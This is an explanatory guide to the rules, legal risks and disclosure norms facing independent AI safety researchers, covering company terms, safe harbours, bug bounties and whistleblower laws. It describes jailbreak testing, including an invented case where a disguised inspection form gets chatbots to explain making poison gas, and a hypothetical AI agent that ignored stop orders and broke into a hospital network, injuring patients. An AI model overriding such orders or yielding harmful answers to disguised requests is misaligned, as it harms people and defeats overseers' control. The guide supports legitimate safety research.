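OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its *Services Agreement* for businesses and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* more specifically forbids users to intentionally get around its guardrails by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, such as by jailbreaking, unless they have the company's prior authorisation. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Looking for jailbreaks is a large part of independent safety testing, so researchers often break these rules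 even if they report everything they find and harm nobody.

Google's reviewers and automated systems look for attempts to circumvent safety protections, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. But Google allows exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, which it announced in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. As written, this is better for researchers than a ban without exceptions, but they may not find out whether Google thinks an exception covers their work until it has already objected.

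OpenAI forbids individual users to extract outputs automatically. A researcher who needs thousands of answers can instead use the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, because OpenAI's business terms allow whatever extraction the API permits. Anthropic forbids using its models to circumvent the guardrails of other companies' services, so someone who asks Claude to write attacks on a rival chatbot may break both Anthropic's rules and the other company's. Anthropic's rules on hacking make an exception for authorised security research, but its rules on weapons make none for researchers testing whether Claude would help build a weapon.

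Much safety research breaks none of these rules. For example, a researcher can normally measure how often a model flatters people, invents facts or gives different advice in different languages. Anthropic states that triggering one of its automatic blocks is not by itself a violation. The rules mainly affect researchers who test whether a determined attacker could defeat the safeguards, because they have to do what the attacker would do.

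Anthropic lets people apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These could help a biologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering the safeguards. A researcher who wants to attack the safeguards should still ask for written permission, because the programmes don't obviously authorise that.

### Seven companies in 2024

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared how seven companies treated outside researchers in early 2024. Several companies have since changed their terms, but the comparison explains where the current proposals came from.

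| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Appeal process found | Researcher suspensions known to Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Google | None | No | None reported |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's discretion | No | Yes |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at the company's discretion | No | None reported |
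| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes, more than any other company |
| Cohere | No formal safe harbour, but its policy allowed attacks on the model if the tester reported harmful results | No | None reported |

Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity. The case they did describe was that of the artist Reid Southen, a contributor to their paper who had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation, and the lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned people that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from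 You".

Fear of suspension also affected what researchers studied. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text instead of more provocative images. Others waited for someone else to go first, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and run without an account. The public therefore probably learned more about models that were convenient to test than about equally risky models that were harder to test.

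This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's contributors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that it left out people the rules had deterred entirely, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. But people who join a paper calling for safe harbours may have had worse experiences than most.

OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear what that covered. A year later, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

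### Suspension and appeal

OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its terms, that the law requires it, or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The last reason could apply to a researcher who has broken no specific rule. Anthropic can act on suspicion alone, and may warn users or slow, limit or end their access. A researcher often needs the same account for unrelated work, so one risky experiment can endanger several projects.

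Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new account and forbids other people from giving them access. A colleague who helps a banned researcher could lose their own account too.

OpenAI lets people appeal by contacting its support team. Its terms set no deadline for an answer and do not mention an independent reviewer. Anthropic now also has an appeal process and publishes some results. According to its *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. For the previous six months, its *Transparency Hub* recorded 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake in 2026 or become more willing to correct its mistakes.

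These figures cover all kinds of users, including people who broke Anthropic's rules on where its services are available. They don't show how many researchers lost their accounts or how their appeals went. A mistaken ban may also be harder to recognise when the user is a researcher, because the record does contain attempts to get dangerous answers.

If an appeal to OpenAI fails, the terms require most disputes to go to a private arbitrator after up to 60 days of informal negotiation. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, but few people think about lawsuits when they sign up. In most cases OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year, so someone who lost six months of research could recover very little.

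Under the terms, OpenAI also keeps the right to enforce a rule even if it has delayed doing so, so a researcher who has tested its safeguards for years without trouble can still lose the account.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Breaking the terms can also lead to a legal claim. OpenAI's arbitration rules let either side ask a court to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. Longpre and colleagues were more concerned about two American laws that apply more broadly.

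The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. An account holder has permission to use a developer's chatbot, so the developer would have to argue that a jailbreak exceeded that permission. Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis of such attacks complicated.

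Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could claim that its safeguards are such measures. This argument seems stronger for a safeguard that prevents a model from reproducing a novel than for one that prevents it from explaining how to make a poison.

Longpre and colleagues took most of their examples of these laws in use from ordinary computer security, where companies have threatened or sued people who reported flaws. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's argument, in response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper had hacked its model to produce evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a powerful opponent, which is different from suing an academic over a jailbreak. But a researcher without a legal budget might reasonably stop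 work after a single threatening letter.

A developer's promise not to sue doesn't prevent prosecutors from bringing criminal charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, said this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A study of racial bias, for example, may not involve a security flaw. Knowingly generating certain images is also a crime in some places, even to test whether a model will produce them.

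### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. Under one, a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms that prohibit the research. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith.

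Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would let researchers appeal, restore accounts it had suspended by mistake, and not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. Researchers would have to stay within the agreed scope, protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

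In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into flaws in its websites and computer systems. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks through a different channel, but the policy doesn't extend the promise to them, so a person who finds a jailbreak could have less legal protection than one who finds a way into Anthropic's customer database.

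#### Who decides what counts as good faith

Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher acted in good faith, although it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its policy. Longpre and colleagues considered this kind of clause the most important thing to change. A company with sole discretion can withdraw its protection from someone whose findings embarrass it. Even if it never does, researchers can't rely on that protection when they choose a project.

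"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested that universities, non-profits or a public research programme could approve researchers in place of the developers. Each institution would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests, and would answer for any misuse by the people it approved. Meta had used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. However, developers could still exclude their critics by choosing only friendly institutions.

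A developer that wants to keep control of access could commit to fair appeals instead. Researchers would register their names, affiliations, topics and dates before starting. When the safeguards flagged an account, staff would check whether its activity matched a registered project. If they suspended the account anyway, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

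This process works well for a university laboratory but is less promising for someone who works alone, because one proposed test is whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. Some independent AI safety researchers have no such affiliation, and they are also the least able to fight a suspension. They would need a non-profit to vouch for them, and the non-profit would need some way of judging their work.

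#### The misuse objection

The obvious danger is that someone who wants to build a weapon will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the law or failed to report a flaw would lose it. A criminal who invoked a legal safe harbour would have to show that he had followed the disclosure rules. This answer is convincing for lawsuits because they come after the event.

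It is less convincing for account suspensions. A developer has to react while the requests are coming in, and a biologist testing the safeguards may type the same words as a terrorist. A finding of bad faith comes too late if the model has already given the terrorist a working method.

Registration reduces this risk, since few terrorists would want to give a developer their name, employer and planned topics beforehand. The developer could also promise not to suspend researchers but leave its safeguards running, so the model could still refuse to answer. The remaining danger comes from impostors and from approved researchers who misuse their position. Longpre and colleagues thought the benefits would outweigh this danger but acknowledged that more evidence was needed. It may make sense to protect most testing broadly and require advance approval for the few subjects, such as pathogens, where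 a single successful answer could be catastrophic.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it commit to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The commitments apply only to systems the company owns or controls. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, had argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. HackerOne lists their proposal and a later paper on flaw disclosure, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, among those its framework follows.

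According to the guidance in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the framework covers tests for unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. Under the framework, a company should try to agree with the researcher on whether they acted in good faith and, if that fails, look to common standards rather than decide alone. It may not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. These terms are much better for researchers than letting the company decide alone, but the guidance names no independent judge for disputes that the standards don't settle.

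HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so researchers still need to check whether the model they want to test is included. The commitments also don't explicitly promise to keep accounts open. An exemption from the terms should remove the most likely reason for a suspension, but it doesn't give researchers a right to get an account back.

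No frontier developer appears to have announced adopting the AI version. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, and Anthropic runs reporting programmes on the platform, but that doesn't mean it accepted these terms. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. Researchers who use HackerOne should look for the badge on each programme's page before relying on the protection.

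### Reporting a flaw

Before contacting anyone to coordinate disclosure of a flaw in an AI model, a researcher should confirm that the flaw is real and decide whether it is too dangerous to publish at all. She should collect no more dangerous material than she needs to confirm the flaw.

The report has to let the company reproduce the problem. For security flaws, Anthropic asks for a summary, the flaw's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, evidence such as screenshots, and any likely effects or suggested repairs. It also asks for one flaw per report and for any plans to publish. For a flaw in a model, the report should also include the exact model name, the date, any settings and earlier messages, and how many attempts succeeded, since a single transcript can't show how often the model fails.

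The right recipient for a report depends on the company and the kind of flaw. Anthropic takes reports of security flaws through HackerOne and reports of jailbreaks through its user safety team. OpenAI invites security reports through its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and runs a separate bounty for safety problems. If a flaw affects several companies, Anthropic asks researchers to report it to each one separately.

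The company should then acknowledge the report, which Anthropic promises to do within three business days for security flaws. The company investigates, fixes the problem if it can, and ideally lets the researcher check the fix.

The researcher also needs a publication date. The usual period in security research is 90 days from the report, according to Longpre and colleagues. A deadline gives the company time to fix the problem but prevents it from blocking publication indefinitely because the fix is unfinished. Anthropic's policy has no fixed deadline. It states that researchers have a right to publish and that the company wants only to coordinate the timing, but it also requires them to wait for written notice before publishing. A researcher who never received that notice would have to choose between publishing and keeping the policy's legal protection.

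OpenAI follows somewhat different rules when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), an engineer checks each finding, another person reviews the report, and OpenAI sends it privately. OpenAI normally waits for the owner's consent before publishing and sets no strict deadline. But it may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the owner doesn't respond or is unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect the public. It may also inform government bodies that handle software vulnerabilities. These exceptions are a useful model for researchers who report flaws to OpenAI, though the policy doesn't give those researchers the same rights.

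### A flaw in two developers' models

The following case is invented. On 1 March, a researcher discovers that a request disguised as a fire inspection form gets chatbots from two developers, Alder and Birch, to explain how to make a poisonous gas. It works in 34 of 50 attempts on Alder's chatbot and 21 of 50 on Birch's. She stops testing and sends each company a separate report. She tells both that another developer has the same problem and that she plans to publish on 30 May, 90 days later.

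Alder replies in two days and makes a repair by 10 April. The researcher tries the form 50 more times and it fails each time, but a reworded version works six times in 50. Alder fixes that too in early May. It wants to announce the repair, but the researcher asks it not to describe the disguise, since the disguise probably still works on Birch's chatbot.

Birch has not answered, so she writes again through its security channel at the end of March. In April she asks a Birch employee she once met at a conference to find the right person. In May she contacts a government computer-security agency, which may be able to reach the company but may not consider a jailbreak part of its job. A week before the deadline, she sends Birch a final warning.

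If she publishes the form on 30 May, anyone can use it on Birch's chatbot, but waiting for Birch to act would let the company keep the flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring her reports. The best choice is probably to publish the kind of harm, both success rates and the dates of her reports, and withhold the disguise until Birch fixes the flaw. Naming Birch would warn the businesses that use its chatbot and put pressure on the company, but it would also show attackers where to look. Since Birch has had three months and several reminders, the case for naming it is fairly strong.

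The deadline is a good reason to disclose that the flaw exists, but not necessarily to publish instructions for using it. A software researcher might publish the complete method at this point, because customers can often protect themselves by switching off the program or blocking the attack if the company won't fix it. But the possible victims of the gas can't do anything useful with the prompt.

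Her agreements could also limit what she can do. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, but the policy containing that promise doesn't cover tests of models. If Alder had the same rules, she would want written confirmation that she could contact Birch. She would also have broken both companies' terms by looking for the flaw, and they could use her reports to identify which accounts to close.

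### Why AI flaws are harder to repair

A repair to a model may only make a bad answer less likely, whereas a repair to ordinary software often removes the faulty code. When the inspection form failed 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 6%. If it were 5%, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher and the company need to agree on how rare a bad answer has to be before they call the flaw fixed.

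Attackers can also reword a request in many ways, as the researcher did. A company that blocks one wording may learn little about why the model accepted it. Larger fixes can involve retraining the model, which might take more than 90 days and introduce new problems.

Outsiders have trouble telling what has changed when a model behaves differently. Longpre and colleagues point out that a refusal could come from a filter on the user's request, from the model or from the software that displays the answer. The company may also update the model during the test, so a result from March can be impossible to reproduce in May even if nobody fixed the flaw. Complete records are therefore more important than they would be with a downloaded program.

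It is also less clear what counts as a flaw. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to read a company's customer database, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss the history of chemical weapons. If the developer replies that the chatbot's answer was intentional, there is nothing to repair and no natural end to the waiting period. A researcher who thinks the developer is wrong should usually publish the disagreement, since keeping it private would protect only the company.

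Some of the most worrying flaws have no obvious repair. If a model sometimes deceives its users, no single prompt causes the problem, and there may be no known way to train the tendency away. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that Longpre and colleagues quote, said that the same norms of giving developers time for repairs and not retaliating against researchers "should eventually apply to AI misalignment disclosures". The norm against retaliation is easy to apply, but a waiting period is harder to justify when the developer has no repair to prepare and people are relying on the model in the meantime.

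### Bounties that require secrecy

Bug bounties solve the permission problem because the developer invites people to attack its model and lets them do what its terms otherwise forbid. It also pays those who succeed. In return, some developers require an NDA, which puts an ordinary account holder under much the same restrictions as an outside evaluator.

OpenAI has offered bounties for finding biological risks in its models since 2025. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten dangerous biological and chemical questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered the same amount for a prompt that worked on five biological questions. Both required an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI turned the scheme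 into an ongoing private programme (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026), which raised the reward to $50,000 and still requires an NDA.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get free access to a version of its latest model and safeguards, which they are authorised to attack. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic can use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

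Both companies have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since it could help someone make a biological weapon. The test questions could be dangerous too, because they point to the information that the companies most want to protect. But an attacker would seldom benefit from learning that a participant had found a universal jailbreak and that the company had repaired it in March, and the rules keep this secret as well. Unless the company announces the results, outsiders can't tell how many participants, if any, defeated the safeguards.

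The secrecy can also slow down repairs at other companies. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. Read literally, this stops them from telling OpenAI that the same prompt works on OpenAI's model, even though Anthropic asks people to do this when they find a security flaw. OpenAI's NDA also covers findings, with no published exception for telling other developers. Anthropic might well agree to such a report if someone asked, but a standing exception would be better because researchers wouldn't have to wait for permission to report an open flaw in a competitor's product.

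Payment is also uncertain. Each company decides whether a submission is good enough, and OpenAI's first two bounties promised the full reward only to the first complete success. Someone who found a different universal jailbreak a day later might have received a smaller award or nothing, and the NDA would still have covered the discovery.

A bounty is probably the safest route for a researcher who mainly wants a dangerous flaw fixed, since it comes with permission and perhaps $50,000. It is a poor choice for someone who wants to tell the public how well the safeguards work. A developer could make bounties more useful for that purpose by letting participants publish the number of successful attacks and the time each repair took, while keeping the prompts secret. Under its own policy, OpenAI can already publish flaws in other companies' software if those companies fail to act, and it generally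 won't take part in their bug bounties.

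## Legal protection and legal pressure

A researcher who can't get permission to publish information about a danger may still be able to report it to a government. Whether the law protects them depends mainly on who employs them, which country's law applies, and whom they tell.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", the staff who handle critical safety risks. According to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules, such as a failure to report an incident. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, so they remain protected if they make an honest mistake.

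Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, and an NDA can't block these reports. The list leaves out journalists, outside researchers, and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects incident reports.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections would probably not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because their dispute concerned contact with outside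 safety groups, and the law does not protect reports to such groups.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law's whistleblower provisions overall but welcomed the protection for internal reports and the requirement to tell staff about their rights.

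SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place for other employees who report violations. An engineer outside the safety team could rely on that statute when reporting a broken rule, but its protection is more doubtful for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

Members of the public can report incidents to the Office, but SB 53 does not protect them from lawsuits or retaliation if they do. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't find out whether a developer reported a particular incident. The Office's annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. New York and Illinois laws that take effect the same month will require faster incident reports, according to METR (2026).

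### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend protection to former employees and contractors. It covers reports of violations of federal law, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would be the most useful for AI safety, since much of what worries researchers breaks no law.

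People could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. A successful complainant would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs.

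The bill defines an employer as anyone who pays a covered person for work. A freelance tester whom a developer pays directly would therefore have protection against that developer. But an evaluation group's employee works for the group, so the bill would stop the group from firing her over a report but probably would not stop the developer from ending the group's access. Groups such as METR that take no payment for evaluations would have an especially weak claim against the developer.

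No contract could waive the bill's rights and remedies, but the bill does not expressly forbid companies from writing NDAs that discourage people from reporting. AIWI wants to add such a ban, modelled on a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It also wants the bill to protect people who go public after reporting has failed, when reporting would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

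Members of the House of Representatives quickly introduced a companion bill, and more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the legislation in a letter of 10 June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. In July 2026 the Senate bill was still with the committee that received it the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

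### Immunity under American trade secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from federal and state trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies regardless of who employs them. It also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal, which keeps them from the public. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation can give the secret to their own lawyer and use it in the case under similar restrictions.

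A blog post fails these conditions because it isn't confidential and its readers aren't all officials or lawyers. A conversation with a journalist may be confidential, but a journalist is neither an official nor, usually, an attorney. The statute allows a person to reach an official "indirectly", so a researcher might claim that the journalist was supposed to pass the information on. That claim would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the disclosure be made solely to report or investigate a violation, since journalists normally want something to publish. Someone who sends the same file to a state investigator and a newspaper has immunity only for the disclosure to the investigator.

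Employers must mention the immunity in any contract governing confidential information that they sign with an employee, individual contractor or consultant. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover exemplary (punitive) damages or legal fees from that person under the federal statute, but the omission does not cancel the NDA. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer to collect evidence.

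### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) protects people who learn through their work that someone has broken EU law. They include employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, former workers, and people working under contractors or suppliers. The breach may be in another organisation they deal with through work, as an outside evaluator deals with a developer. A hobbyist who tests a chatbot at home does not qualify. It is less clear whether the directive covers an academic who tests the chatbot professionally but has no other contact with the developer.

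The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of violations. Koivula and Koch, whose guide for whistleblowers appears on a Future of Life Institute website, say this explicit coverage begins on 2 August 2026. They give the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. The coverage also includes reports of reasonable suspicions and of attempts to conceal a breach.

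To be protected, a report must concern EU law, so reporting a danger is not enough by itself. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model.

People can report to the company, a national authority or an EU body. A national authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, the person may go public. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

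The Directive forbids retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the company must prove that it acted for a justified reason. Courts can order temporary relief, and national law must provide full compensation.

An NDA cannot override these rights. People who follow the Directive are not liable for breach of secrecy, disclosure of trade secrets, defamation or copyright infringement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. However, countries must also set penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

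The Directive's main weakness is that each member state has to write it into its own law. A 2024 European Commission report, cited by Koivula and Koch, found problems in several countries, including with protection against retaliation. Although the Directive sets a common minimum, someone considering whether to report a concern therefore needs advice on the relevant country's law.

#### Reporting to the AI Office

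The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The channel is open to people "professionally connected" to a provider, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the first eight months they had this confidentiality but not the Directive's explicit protection, which was due to begin in August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025).

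Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to be better protected than reports made directly to an EU body. The Directive provides the same protection for both, so they were probably unsure how national courts would apply it.

People without a professional connection to an AI company can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but they must give their names, and the tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that those articles contain the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including incident reporting and cybersecurity. Only companies that build products on someone else's model can formally complain about those duties, through a separate channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers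 using general-purpose AI models*. An independent researcher without a professional connection could still write to the AI Office about a hidden incident, but has no formal complaint procedure.

| Law or channel | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy | Effect on an NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; probably not contractors or evaluators' staff | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, temporary court order, legal fees | An NDA cannot block a protected report |
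| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors; evaluators' staff mainly against their own employer | Violations of federal law, serious dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | A contract could not waive the rights, but the bill does not expressly ban restrictive NDAs |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through work, including evaluators' staff | Violations of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | The company, national authorities, EU bodies and, in some cases, the public | Compensation, temporary relief, burden of proof on the company | No liability for a necessary disclosure |
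| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Violations of the AI Act | AI Office | Anonymity; other remedies come from the Directive | As under the Directive |
| US trade secret immunity | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | US officials, attorneys, sealed court filings | Immunity from trade secret claims | Unclear whether the owner can still sue for breach of contract |

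### An incident that nobody reported

Suppose an employee of an independent evaluation group is checking a large developer's monitoring records under an NDA. She finds that an AI agent, which the developer was using internally, ignored orders to stop and broke into a hospital's network. The hospital's drug-dispensing system failed, and several patients were injured. A manager tells her that the company never reported the incident because it blames the hospital's software. The developer then refuses to let her group publish anything about it.

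#### Her options in California

Loss of control of a frontier model that causes injury is a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the developer had 15 days to report it. The employee can report it to the Office of Emergency Services herself, but the Attorney General may be the better choice, because the Office doesn't have to review her report and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

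Trade secret immunity should cover a confidential report to either, since she suspects a specific violation of law. SB 53's protection against retaliation probably doesn't apply to her. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the law defines a covered employee by their responsibilities without specifying the employer, and her job is to assess these risks. But the surrounding provisions describe the developer's own workforce, and legislators removed contractors during drafting, so she shouldn't rely on this argument.

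California's general whistleblower statute might protect an independent researcher from her own employer, but the developer is the one with a reason to punish her. It could end her group's access or sue over the NDA. If she publishes a blog post, she also loses trade secret immunity, even if officials have ignored her report for a year.

#### Her options in the EU

Now suppose she works in Berlin under a German contract, and the developer sells the same model in Europe. The injuries should make this a serious incident that the AI Act requires the developer to report. The developer might argue that the Act does not cover an incident involving only internal use, but selling the model in Europe weakens that argument.

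She can report anonymously to the AI Office or go to a national authority. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access the model, require corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

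The NDA does not make her liable for disclosing what she reasonably thinks is necessary to reveal the breach. She should still leave out training methods unrelated to the hospital. She should also be careful with any memo from the developer's lawyers, because the Directive does not change national rules on legal privilege.

If the authority takes no appropriate action by its deadline, she can publish. She may be able to publish at once if the agent is still running with the same access and could attack another hospital. The Directive also protects the organisation she works for, so the developer should not be able to cancel its contract with her group in retaliation.

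These rights may not apply in the United States. Koivula and Koch say that EU law must govern the professional relationship, so a colleague in California could send the same report to Brussels and have no such protection. American trade secret immunity also covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials, which does not obviously include the AI Office. A developer could conceivably sue in the United States over a disclosure that German law protects, so she should see a lawyer before making one.

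Someone unsure whether an incident is serious can also get advice before reporting it. Koivula and Koch describe AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets people inside AI companies ask experts questions anonymously without disclosing confidential information. Psst, another support group, stores encrypted accounts of people's concerns and can wait to contact someone until others raise similar ones.

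### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's door with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, from OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI. OpenAI wanted material including his communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

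Within a few months, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company and was challenging OpenAI's shift towards a for-profit business.

The recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas included Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to uncover possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said OpenAI was not suing Encode or its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

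The recipients called the demands overly broad and thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about any part Musk had played in founding the group, according to a San Francisco Standard article quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy Brained, Sues Nonprofits*, which summarises the same newspaper's reporting, says the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Encode did not exist. Encode had also supported SB 53, which made the subpoena look like punishment for lobbying. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

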